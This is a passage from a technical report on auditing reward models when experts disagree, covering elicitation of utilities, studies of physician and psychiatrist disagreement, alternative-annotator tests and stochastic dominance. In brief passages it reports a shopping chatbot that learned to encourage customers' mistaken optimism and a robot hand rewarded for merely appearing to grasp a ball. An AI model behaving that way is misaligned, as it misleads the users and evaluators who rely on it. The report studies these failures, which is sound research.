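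The elicitation questions described earlier state the outcomes and their probabilities in order to fix p. If the auditor says the operation has a 50% chance of success, and B and D accept this, both answer 2.5 years.

Most comparisons used to train reward models don't state outcomes, so annotators have to guess what would follow from each response. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how wrong such guesses can be. They trained two shopping chatbots with feedback from a language model that played the customer. One chatbot learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the customer saw a simulated outcome. Then 200 people used one chatbot or the other to look for a product with a required feature. They rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product had the feature.

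| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Share of buyers returning the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The participants' requirements stayed the same, so their ratings probably fell by more than a point on a five-point scale because of what they learned. Their earlier ratings had reflected a mistaken forecast, and training had rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it. A reward model trained on such ratings would score responses partly by how good they make the future look.

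Showing experts what happened works less well in medicine. In the shopping task, the product either had the feature or didn't, but a patient can die through bad luck after a good decision to operate, and a physician who learns only of the death may rate the recommendation lower. An audit question should instead list all the possible outcomes with their probabilities.

### When stated probabilities aren't enough

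Experts may not believe the probabilities they are given. If D hears "50%" but suspects that the figure is out of date, D may settle on 60%, halfway to the original forecast. The operation then has an expected utility of 0.60, so D still prefers it to the sure years and still looks bolder than B. The auditor can detect this by asking experts after each answer what probability they had in mind. This also separates disbelief from the misweighing of probabilities discussed earlier. An expert who reports 60% doubts the stated figure, while one who reports 50% but chooses as if it were 42% is misweighing it.

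Experts also fill in details that the question leaves out, such as the patient's age or whether a second operation is possible. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) provides some evidence of how much this matters. In one part of HealthBench, OpenAI's dataset for testing medical AI, physicians judged whether AI responses met particular criteria. Other physicians had labelled some of the health questions as missing information or ambiguously phrased, and other questions as medically uncertain even with full information.

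| Type of question | Cases | Cases in which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing information or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

If missing information caused the whole excess in the last row, supplying it would cut disagreement across these cases from about 19% to 13%, leaving roughly two-thirds of the disagreements. The reduction could be smaller, because the incomplete questions may have been harder to judge for other reasons, and nobody tested this by supplying the information and asking again. The labels explain only about 3% of the variance in where physicians disagreed. No physician judged the same case twice, so we don't know how much of the disagreement comes from individual physicians' inconsistency.

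Experts with the same complete information will still make different forecasts if they differ in skill. For example, two radiologists might each examine 100 patients, 20 of whom have pneumonia. Both consider a missed case four times as bad as a false alarm, so both should diagnose anyone whose chance of pneumonia is above 20%. The more skilled radiologist suspects pneumonia in 25 patients, 19 of whom have it. The less skilled one suspects it in 45, 16 of whom have it. Both diagnose everyone they suspect, since the chance of pneumonia in those groups is 76% and 36%. Their values are identical, but someone who saw only their diagnosis rates of 25% and 45% might conclude that the less skilled radiologist worries more about missing a case.

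Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied this problem in real radiologists. Economists had usually attributed differences in diagnosis rates to preferences alone, but Chan and colleagues show that data on similar groups of patients can partly separate preferences from skill. According to Health Imaging, a trade publication, the study covered 4.67 million chest X-rays, and skill accounted for 39% of the variation in diagnoses and 78% of the variation in missed cases. A summary from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. If radiologists had differed only in caution, those who diagnosed it more often would have missed fewer. *The role of diagnostic skill*, published by Microeconomic Insights, explains that, as in the example of the imaginary radiologists,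 less skilled radiologists diagnose more patients to be safe because a missed case is worse than a false alarm.

### A diagnostic sequence

To apply these precautions, an auditor can first elicit each expert's forecasts and utilities separately. The auditor asks how likely each outcome is without mentioning its value, and states the probabilities when asking about utilities. The auditor then recomputes every expert's ranking using the same forecasts. In the following example, expert A gives the operation a 30% chance of success, and the shared forecast is 50%.

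| Expert | Own forecast | Choice with own forecast | Choice with shared forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 3.5 sure years | Operation |
| B | 50% | 3.5 sure years | 3.5 sure years |
| D | 70% | Operation | 3.5 sure years |

B and D disagreed only about the facts. A and B agreed only because A's pessimism about the operation offset A's greater tolerance of risk. A reward model that scores the operation higher would have seemed to match D's preferences, but with shared forecasts it matches A's.

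The choice of shared forecast matters, and experts may dispute it. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, discusses a "science court" whose judges would rule on the factual part of controversies over technology. He warns that it is intrinsically difficult to show that something has no effect. An auditor may have the same difficulty with rare side effects. One solution is to repeat the calculation over a range of forecasts. A prefers the operation if its chance of success is above 35%, and B and D prefer it above 59%, so their values lead to different choices only when the chance is between those figures. If the experts can agree that the chance is at least 60%, they needn't agree on a more precise figure, and a model that rejects the operation is wrong by all their standards.

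Next, the auditor gives every expert the same missing information, such as the records of 100 similar patients, and asks again for forecasts and choices to check whether the experts behave as the calculation predicts. They should answer privately, because in a group discussion some might agree out of deference. The auditor should also ask some experts again without new information, to see how often their answers change anyway. Only changes beyond that rate count as an effect of the evidence.

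Most reward models can't output a forecast, but the auditor can vary the chance of success stated in a response and find the point at which the model starts to score the operation above the alternative. A switch near 35% matches A's attitude to this choice, and one near 59% matches B's. If the model scores the operation higher even at a stated chance of 10%, its scores probably don't depend on the stated chance.

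| Result | What it implies about the reward model |
|---|---|
| The experts agree once they share forecasts, and the model agrees with them | Its earlier divergence from one expert came from that expert's forecast and is not a fault. |
| The experts agree, and the model joins them only when a response states the probabilities | It probably learned a wrong forecast. The repair is better factual data. |
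| The experts agree, and the model differs even when a response states the probabilities | It either has values that none of these experts share or ignores probabilities. Both are likely faults. |
| The experts still disagree with shared forecasts | Their utilities differ, so divergence from one of them is not enough to show a fault. |
| The experts see the same evidence and still make different forecasts | The facts remain open, and the auditor should report the finding separately for each forecast. |

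The calculation and the repeated answers may also conflict. If B and D come to agree on a forecast but D still recommends the operation, D's elicited utility function probably leaves out something D cares about, such as the patient's wish to try everything. The auditor should then correct the utility function before using it to judge the model.

### The study of three psychiatrists

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) argue that expert disagreement about AI responses can reflect principled differences that better measurement would not remove. They wrote mental-health messages from imaginary users and collected 360 responses, 90 each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then rated every response from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which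 model had written it. The study calls the psychiatrists A, B and C, but this report numbers them to avoid confusion with the imaginary experts.

| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Alpha | Mean, psychiatrist 1 | Mean, psychiatrist 2 | Mean, psychiatrist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
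| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The intraclass correlation in this table is the share of the variance that comes from differences between the responses, which is not the definition given earlier. Lasting disagreement and inconsistency therefore both lower it. By a common guideline, values below 0.40 are poor. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

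Jafari and colleagues report that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, although their figures show slightly more disagreement about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The average distance of a rating from the three psychiatrists' mean was 0.602 points for those responses, 0.598 for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm, and 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

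In interviews after the ratings, psychiatrist 1 reported looking first for anything that could hurt the user. Psychiatrist 2 cared most about whether a response would lead someone to seek help, and psychiatrist 3 stressed the user's culture and circumstances. Their ratings differed most on boundaries, with a gap of 1.69 points. Psychiatrist 3 gave a high score only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional, and gave 92% of the responses a 2. Psychiatrist 1 was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and that an average of their ratings represents none of them.

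The evidence shows that some of the disagreement is stable. Even with the widest spread a five-point scale allows, the mean of 360 ratings has a standard error of about 0.11, so random inconsistency can't explain a gap of 1.69 between psychiatrists' average ratings. But the paper acknowledges that each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so we don't know how much of their disagreement about individual responses, including those in the suicide cases, would persist if they rated them again.

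The negative alpha for boundaries is also inconclusive. Jafari and colleagues interpret it to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, others scored low. But if one of two raters always gave 4 and the other always gave 2, alpha would be about −1 even though neither was reacting to the responses. The positive intraclass correlation for boundaries implies that the psychiatrists' scores rose and fell together slightly. Alpha was also negative for three other factors, but so close to zero that chance could explain it.

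A better scale might have removed much of the gap on boundaries. A score of 2 was for responses that gave no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment. A score of 4 required a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care where needed. A response that recommended a professional, gave no disclaimer and didn't overstep fits half of each description. Psychiatrist 3 seems to have scored such responses on the missing disclaimer, and psychiatrist 1 on the rest. Separate questions about disclaimers and referrals would probably have produced more agreement. The psychiatrists might still have disagreed about how much a disclaimer matters, but the study didn't measure these trade-off weights.

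The harm scores also pose a problem for the claim of coherence. The paper treats high harm scores as meaning more harm, so it reports that psychiatrist 3 found the responses both more harmful and less helpful than the others did. On the printed scales, however, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. If the psychiatrists used those scales, psychiatrist 3 considered the responses safer than the other two did. It would be easy to find a coherent philosophy in those ratings too, which is a reason not to rely on explanations devised after the ratings. Three raters are also too few to distinguish a philosophy that many psychiatrists share from one person's habits. In HealthBench, where 186 physicians gave yes-or-no judgements, Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variance. Consistently strict or lenient raters may therefore matter less in other settings,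 though yes-or-no judgements can hide differences that a five-point scale reveals.

Some of the disagreement was also about facts. The psychiatrists rated likelihood of harm by forecasting whether the user would act on harmful content, with a 2 meaning a 51–80% chance and a 4 meaning 1–20%. Psychiatrist 2 warned that a cold response may make a person close the chat, and psychiatrist 1 could dispute that prediction while sharing the same values. Psychiatrist 2 also said of the imagined user, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Jafari and colleagues doubt that further discussion would help, since it might only produce conformity. But the study didn't give the psychiatrists a shared description of the user or shared probabilities, so it doesn't show how much disagreement would remain if they had them.

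A developer who averages such ratings should therefore expect a reward model that matches no psychiatrist well. An auditor can't use the ratings as a standard, because they don't show how much a point of empathy is worth relative to a point of safety. The study gives good reason to investigate disagreement before averaging the ratings, but it doesn't show that the three psychiatrists have different utility functions.

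### Beliefs about the AI system

Experts may also disagree about what the AI system can do. Suppose two physicians assign a utility of 1 to a correct dose recommendation, 0 to a wrong one, and 0.9 to a referral to a pharmacist. If the first believes the AI gets doses right 95% of the time and the second believes it does so 85% of the time, the first will want it to recommend a dose and the second will want it to refer the patient. A reward model trained on the first physician's labels would then conflict with the second's preferences, even though the physicians have the same values.

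*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) tested whether people's beliefs about a system affect their preferences. One group of participants watched a self-driving car drive well, another watched it drift and crash, and a control group saw neither video. All three groups then chose between faster and more cautious driving in 15 pairs of clips. Those who had seen the crash preferred caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis covered 46 people per group, after attention checks removed over 40% of the original participants, and counted only answers given with extremely high confidence. The result is modest evidence that beliefs about the system affect preferences, though watching a crash may also make people care more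 about safety, which would be a change in values.

Dandekar and colleagues also simulated the effect on training. Their agent had to reach a goal near cliffs and made random moves at one of four rates. The simulated labeller assumed one of these rates, not necessarily the right one. At three of the four actual rates, the agent did best when the labeller's assumption was correct. At the two highest rates, labellers who assumed a perfect agent taught it to walk too close to the edge. Therefore, if experts in an audit judge what the AI should do, the auditor should tell them the AI's measured error rate, or at least ask what rate they assume.

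Beliefs also affect how an auditor should read feedback that people have already given. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall a simulated robot hand that evaluators rewarded for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. Someone who knows what the evaluators believed can credit the reward to grasping. In their mathematical model, an evaluator's feedback is

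feedback = Σ (believed strength of feature) × (value of feature).

An auditor who knows an expert's feedback and beliefs can try to solve for the expert's values. Suppose that a physician scores a reassuring answer 0.8, and believes it to be fully reassuring and fully accurate. The values the physician places on reassurance and accuracy then add up to 0.8, but either could be zero. If the physician assumes that an answer is reassuring exactly when it is accurate, more feedback of this kind won't help. The auditor needs an answer that the physician knows to be reassuring and false. If it scores 0.1, reassurance is worth 0.1 and accuracy 0.7. Lang and Forré prove that the values can be fully recovered when the expert's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. Their work is theoretical and assumes that the auditor knows those beliefs. In practice, the auditor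 would have to ask about them when collecting the feedback.

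## Testing whether a reward model differs from experts more than they differ from one another

Experts may still disagree after an auditor has corrected for their inconsistency and given them the same forecasts. The auditor can then compare the reward model's distance from the experts with their distance from one another. If the model is no farther from the experts than they are from each other, its divergence from one of them doesn't distinguish it from another expert. Researchers have developed statistical tests of this kind to decide whether a language model can replace a human annotator. Those tests compare ratings and labels, so an auditor would have to adapt them to utility functions. An auditor most needs the tests when experts have lasting differences, but they can be very lenient in that case.

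### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares a model with at least three annotators who label the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out one annotator at a time and checks, for each item, whether the model or that annotator is closer to the others' answers. For numerical answers, this amounts to checking which is closer to the others' average, and for categories, which agrees with more of the others. A tie counts in favor of both.

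Let M be the share of items on which the model is at least as close as the annotator, and H the share on which the annotator is at least as close as the model. The model beats that annotator if a paired t-test rejects the hypothesis

M ≤ H − ε.

The margin ε accounts for the higher cost of human annotators. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Because the researcher runs one test for each annotator, some wins could be due to chance, so the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction sets a stricter limit on each p-value. The winning rate is the share of annotators whom the model beats after this correction, and the model passes if this rate is at least 0.5.

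Here is an invented example with three experts and 100 questions, using the margin of 0.2.

| Expert left out | Model closer | Expert closer | Tie | M | H | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| Second | 42 | 45 | 13 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.036 |
| Third | 35 | 55 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Without the correction, the model would beat two of the three experts, since two p-values are below 0.05. With three tests, the correction lowers the limit to 0.009 for the smallest p-value and 0.018 for the next. The model then beats only the first expert, so it fails with a winning rate of one-third. If the auditor asked 200 questions and the proportions stayed the same, the second expert's p-value would fall to 0.005 and the model would pass. It would beat the second expert only because of the margin, since that expert is closer to the other experts slightly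 more often than the model is.

The margin makes sense for someone who wants to save money on annotators, but an auditor looking for faults has no such saving to consider. The margin also greatly affects the result. When Calderon and colleagues varied the margin, ε, for four language models, all four passed on all but two of the datasets when ε was above 0.3, and all four failed on all but one when ε was below 0.05. An auditor should therefore choose the margin before seeing the results, and report whether a smaller one would change them.

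The main experiments covered six language models and ten datasets, three of which had expert annotators. Without examples in their prompts, two models passed the test on the dataset in which experts rated emotional support for queer young people, but none passed it on the two in which experts compared chatbot conversations or rated summaries.

The summaries also showed that the test can pass a model that mostly gives the most common answer. Human annotators had given 89% of the summaries the top mark for consistency with the source text. A small model, Mistral-7B, also gave mostly top marks and passed the test for consistency, although its ratings correlated only 0.12 with the humans'. Other models gave the top mark about 30% of the time and did worse. An audit in which most questions have the same obvious answer could likewise pass a model that always gives that answer. Calderon and colleagues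 suggest reweighting the items to correct for the imbalance.

### AltRA-Test

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to answer every question, which is a lot to ask of physicians. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by comparing panels instead of individuals.

To run the test, the researcher draws a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and three human answers to each item, then copies this all-human panel and replaces one random answer per item with the model's. Krippendorff's alpha measures the agreement in each panel, R_h for the humans and R_m for the mixed panel. For panels of three, the mixed panel's disagreement may exceed the humans' by up to 10%, which gives a margin of 0.1 × (1 − R_h). If R_h is 0.40, for example, the margin is 0.06, and R_m must be reliably above 0.34. The researcher repeats the procedure several hundred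 times with new samples, a method called the bootstrap. The model passes if R_m is above R_h minus the margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

Omar and colleagues tested AltRA-Test on simulated annotators who made random errors on items with known answers. With 200 items, models that made fewer errors than the humans passed 98% of the time, and models that made more passed about 1% of the time. When both tests wrongly passed models at the same rate, AltRA-Test passed more of the models that were better than the humans than the alternative annotator test did.

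The simulations also covered errors that all the humans share. These matter because a method of eliciting utilities can bias every expert in the same direction. When the humans tended to make the same mistake and the model didn't, worse models passed the alternative annotator test 18% of the time and AltRA-Test 2% of the time. Both tests also failed about a tenth of the better models, because a model that avoids the experts' shared mistake agrees with them less.

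On 20 real datasets, 18 language models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). They passed in 95 if each model used its best prompting method, though choosing the method after seeing the results favours the models. In 49 of the 71 passes, agreement rose when the model replaced a human. One dataset, of labelled photographs, had known correct answers. On that dataset, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

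Other evidence for comparing mixed panels comes from medicine, where researchers call such comparisons tests of interchangeability or expert equivalence. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing of Automated Neonatal Seizure Detection* (Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues, 2025) compared several such tests on real and simulated markings of seizures in newborn babies' brain recordings, varying the number of raters, how much they agreed and how rare seizures were. The test that best recognised expert-level performance replaced experts with the AI system and measured the change in the panel's agreement, as AltRA-Test does.

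There is a correct answer to whether a photograph shows a cat, or whether a baby is having a seizure, so agreement among experts on such tasks is evidence that they are right. But there may be no correct risk attitude for a panel to agree on, so passing a test of risk attitudes shows only that a model differs from the experts no more than they differ from one another.

### Replacing ratings with certainty equivalents

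An auditor could adapt either test by replacing the ratings with certainty equivalents. The auditor would ask the experts for their certainty equivalents of about 100 gambles with different stakes and probabilities, and find the reward model's certainty equivalents for the same gambles. These are all in years, so the auditor doesn't have to put the experts' utilities on a common scale.

The auditor could also compare utility differences. For each pair of options, each expert's elicited utility function and the model's rescaled scores both give a difference in expected utility. The experts' differences show how much each choice matters to them, but the result of the comparison depends on the convention of rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1. A simpler version uses only the choices, such as whether each expert prefers R to 3.5 years for certain, and treats them as categories.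 It needs no common scale, but it can't distinguish small errors from large ones.

AltRA-Test would reduce the work for each expert. With 100 gambles and three answers to each, 15 physicians could answer 20 questions apiece, whereas the alternative annotator test would need at least three physicians to answer all 100. Nearly half of the participants in the heart-transplant study gave up on a shorter questionnaire. But AltRA-Test ignores who gave each answer, so it can't show which experts the model differs from.

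When Omar and colleagues measured agreement on numerical answers by root mean squared error, worse models passed 9% of the time, above the intended maximum of 5%. Krippendorff's alpha has a version for numbers that avoids this measure. The mathematical guarantee for AltRA-Test assumes a finite list of possible answers, which the auditor can provide by rounding certainty equivalents to the nearest three months. Both tests also treat the items as a random sample, but gambles written by the auditor are not a random sample of the choices patients face, so a pass supports conclusions only about similar gambles. The auditor should also correct for the experts' inconsistency, since noise can reverse such comparisons.

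### Why wide disagreement makes a pass easy

Experts A, B and C value R, the even chance of 10 years or nothing, at 5, 2.5 and 0.625 years. The distances between them are 2.5 years (A and B), 1.875 years (B and C) and 4.375 years (A and C), an average of 2.92. Suppose a reward model passes if its average distance from the three experts is below 2.92 years. A model would then pass if it valued R anywhere from 0 to about 5.6 years. It could give R no value, or value it at 5.5 years, which would make it mildly risk-seeking, unlike any of the experts.

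The alternative annotator test is somewhat stricter. Suppose every question offers an even chance of some number of years or nothing, and the model always values the gamble at the same fraction of the top prize. With the utility functions of A, B and C, the pattern for R then repeats on every question, so the model beats a given expert either every time or never.

| Model's value for R | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C | Average distance | Experts beaten in the alternative annotator test |
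|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 2.7 | A |
| 2.7 years | 2.3 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 | A, B and C |
| 5 years | 0 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 2.3 | A and C |
| 5.5 years | 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 2.8 | C |
| The expert's two colleagues, on average | 3.4 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.9 | – |

A model needs to beat two of the three experts, so the models that value R at 0 and 5.5 years fail. Any value from 0.625 to 5 years passes, which is the full range between the most and least cautious experts, so the test is still very permissive. A and C are easy to beat because each is far from the average of the other two experts. B is hard to beat because B lies near the middle, but a model can pass without beating B.

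Comparing mixed panels doesn't solve the problem. When the model replaces one of three experts, one of the panel's three distances is still between two experts, and the other two are between the model and an expert. The panel's average disagreement therefore falls whenever the model's average distance from the experts is below 2.92 years, the same threshold as in the simple rule. Allowing disagreement to rise by 10% extends the passing range to about 6.1 years. AltRA-Test's exact limits would differ because it also adjusts for the agreement expected by chance, which depends on how the answers vary across all the gambles.

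Calderon and colleagues warn that disagreement can also make their test harder to pass. If annotators answer inconsistently, the model may be closer than the annotator on some items but not on others, and its advantage may not be statistically significant. Lasting differences make the test easier to pass in the example, because A is far from the others on every question and a model in the middle is always closer to them than A is.

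In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) tested a product made by their employer, Redpine, which sells access to scientific literature. Two AI judges decided whether answers to medical questions stated, contradicted or didn't address certain claims. Three biomedical experts judged 154 of the same cases. Both AI judges beat all three experts at the margin of 0.2, but the experts disagreed with one another, so Dorm and Vesterbacka had to interpret what the result meant.

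Dorm and Vesterbacka declined to treat this as proof that the judges were adequate, because the test "gets easier the more a panel disagrees among itself". They had decided before the experts began that an adequate judge needed an alpha of at least 0.80 on whether an answer stated a claim and 0.667 on the three-way label. The experts reached only 0.53 and 0.49. The AI judges agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with one another, but Dorm and Vesterbacka describe this as alignment with a noisy panel, not superiority to it. Their caution is more credible because a favourable verdict would have helped the company.

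Omar and colleagues also recommend a minimum level of agreement, but a much lower one, advising against the test when the humans' alpha is below 0.2. They base this on simulations in which a model that answered at random passed 62% to 92% of the time when alpha was below 0.05, 6% to 12% of the time when it was between 0.05 and 0.1, and never when it was between 0.1 and 0.2. The experts in the Redpine study would easily meet the 0.2 minimum. That minimum is meant to exclude panels that agree so little that a random model could pass the test, whereas the thresholds of 0.667 and 0.80 are conventional standards for relying on people's labels.

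Neither threshold works well for utility functions. Suppose the auditor asks A, B and C about five even-chance gambles with top prizes of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. Their alpha is about 0.01, so AltRA-Test's rule would exclude them. If the top prizes are instead 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 10 years, alpha rises to about 0.40, because all three experts value the last gamble much more than the others. The panel now qualifies, although the experts' risk attitudes have not changed. An auditor could therefore meet a minimum level of agreement by changing the stakes, even unintentionally. A high threshold would also rule out the contested choices that the audit is meant to examine.

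Some evidence suggests that reward models are less reliable on choices where experts disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 independent human ratings for each of a set of AI responses to open-ended requests. Reward models' scores matched the ratings less well for responses that divided the raters. Part of this drop may be an artefact, because when raters split, their average tends to lie near the middle of the scale, which leaves less variation for a model to track. But if the effect is real, tests based on the experts' spread allow the most error where reward models are least reliable.

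### Compromises that match no expert

A model can also pass by taking a position between the experts that none of them holds. Calderon and colleagues prove that the model with the best possible score on their test gives the annotators' average answer when the answers are numbers, and the majority answer when they are categories. This makes sense if the annotators are all estimating the same quantity with some error, since averaging cancels the errors, but less sense if they want different things.

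If a panel has two physicians with A's utility function and two with C's, the average of their certainty equivalents for R is 2.8 years. A reward model with that value does better on this test than all four physicians, even though its value is 2.2 years from each of theirs. It recommends 4 sure years over R, which is wrong for the two physicians like A, and it recommends R over 2 sure years, which is wrong for the two like C. A model with A's certainty equivalent would agree with two of the physicians on every such choice.

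Majority answers can also be inconsistent with one another. Suppose three experts rank treatments X, Y and Z in the orders X–Y–Z, Y–Z–X and Z–X–Y. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The answers with the best possible score therefore form a cycle, which neither a utility function nor a reward model that assigns each treatment a single number could produce. This is one reason to check a model's verdicts jointly as well as one at a time.

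Omar and colleagues offer an equivalence-test variant of AltRA-Test that can detect some compromises. A model fails if it changes the panel's agreement by more than the margin in either direction. In panels of three drawn from the four physicians, replacing a random member with the compromise model would reduce the average distance between members by 17%. This exceeds the 12.5% margin that Omar and colleagues used in their simulations of this test, so the model would fail if the auditor applied that margin to average distance.

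The equivalence test needs far more data. In the simulations, a model exactly as accurate as the humans passed only 36% of the time with 200 items and 52% with 300. The test also fails models that are less noisy than the experts, because they raise agreement. Failing therefore shows only that the model can be distinguished from an expert.

### Experts in the minority

Both tests favour the views of the largest group. Suppose that nine of ten physicians have A's utility function and one has C's. The average distance between two physicians on the value of R is 0.9 years. A reward model with A's attitude is 0.4 years from the panel on average and passes, although it is 4.4 years from the tenth physician. A model with C's attitude is 3.9 years from the panel on average and fails, although it agrees exactly with a qualified physician. So failing doesn't prove that the model is at fault, unless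 the auditor has another reason to reject the minority's view.

Omar and colleagues simulated panels with two groups that gave different answers. Models that followed the larger group usually passed, but when that group dominated the panel, models that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if they made fewer errors than the humans.

They therefore propose running the test separately within each group, and tried this on DICES-350, a dataset in which 123 people judged the safety of chatbot conversations. Four language models passed when the test drew panels from everyone. They then repeated the test in 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma-3-12B passed in all of them. Gemini-3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx annotators, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others.

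All these failures were narrow, and running 13 tests on a model gives it 13 chances to fail. The Latinx annotators also agreed with one another more than any other group did (an alpha of 0.25), so the margin was smallest for them. The results are a good reason to collect more data from that group, but they aren't strong evidence that the three models misrepresent it.

Physicians with unusual risk attitudes don't necessarily share a gender or an age group, so an auditor may need to group experts in another way, such as by medical specialty. Another option is to group them by their certainty equivalents on some of the gambles and run the test on the others. Using the same answers for both purposes would let random errors determine the groups. Each group also needs at least three answers to every question, so a view that only one or two experts hold can't have its own test. Omar and colleagues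 add that varied answers alone don't distinguish a minority's view from noise, though repeated questions can.

### Comparing the model with each expert

If the panel is too small to divide into groups, the auditor can compare the model with each expert separately. Calderon and colleagues describe a version of their test for a single trusted expert, which compares how well the model and non-experts match that expert's answers. An auditor could use each expert as the standard in turn, and compare how well the model and the other experts match that expert's answers.

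In the earlier table, the model that values R at 5.5 years is closer to A than A's colleagues are on average, but farther from B and C than their colleagues are. The average distance does not show this difference. The auditor can report that the model resembles A, the boldest expert on the panel, and that it would serve patients who want the caution of B or C badly.

The comparison should include the distance to each expert's nearest colleague as well as the average distance to all colleagues. In the panel with two physicians like A and two like C, the compromise model is 2.2 years from every physician, while a physician's colleagues are 2.9 years away on average, so the model again looks better than a colleague. But each physician's nearest colleague agrees with them exactly, and is therefore closer than the model.

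A full list of distances can still miss a serious fault. The model that values R at zero is only 0.6 years from C, while C's nearest colleague, B, is 1.9 years away. But C would reject the model's valuation. R gives a 50% chance of ten years and at worst leaves the patient with none, so anyone who prefers more years to fewer must value it above zero.

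## Findings that hold for every expert's utility function

An auditor can reject a model that gives R no value without interviewing any experts, so neither the experts' inconsistency nor elicitation biases can affect that verdict. Decision theorists reach such verdicts with a method called stochastic dominance. According to the survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*, forms of it date back to 1932, and since about 1970 it has spread through economics, finance, agriculture and other fields. Applying it to reward models is an adaptation.

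### First-order dominance

Let F_X(t) be the probability that option X gives t years or fewer. X first-order dominates Y if

F_X(t) ≤ F_Y(t) for every t, and F_X(t) < F_Y(t) for some t.

In other words, X gives at least as good a chance of exceeding any given number of years. Suppose treatment R has even chances of 10 years or 0, but a reward model prefers a treatment with even chances of 8 years or 0. Both treatments give a 50% chance of exceeding any number of years below 8. From 8 years up to 10, R still gives a 50% chance and the other treatment gives none. R's advantage in expected utility is 0.5 × (u(10) − u(8)), which is positive for every increasing utility function, so the model's preference is wrong under all of them.

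The general reason is that, for a smooth utility function,

E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)] = ∫ u′(t) × [F_Y(t) − F_X(t)] dt.

If an expert thinks more years are always better, the slope u′(t) is never negative. If X dominates Y, the bracket F_Y(t) − F_X(t) is never negative either, so no such expert prefers Y. Conversely, if F_X(t) is higher than F_Y(t) for even one t, an expert who cares about almost nothing except living longer than t years prefers Y. First-order dominance therefore identifies exactly the comparisons on which all experts with increasing utility functions agree.

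The auditor still has to check that the experts' utility functions are increasing. That is a safe assumption for healthy years, but a physician might reasonably prefer 8 years of severe illness to 10.

### Second-order dominance

Now suppose that the model prefers R to 5 sure years. First-order dominance can't settle this comparison, because R gives a better chance of exceeding 7 years and the sure option gives a better chance of exceeding 4. The auditor can get a verdict by considering only utility functions that are increasing and concave, which means that their slope never rises. These are the functions of experts who are never risk-seeking. X second-order dominates Y if

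∫₀ᵗ F_X(s) ds ≤ ∫₀ᵗ F_Y(s) ds for every t, with strict inequality for some t.

The integral on the left equals t minus the average number of years that X gives when years beyond t don't count. The condition therefore requires this average to be at least as high for X as for Y, for every t.

| Years counted up to | Average for 5 sure years | Average for R | Average for 3.5 sure years |
|---|---|---|---|
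| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |

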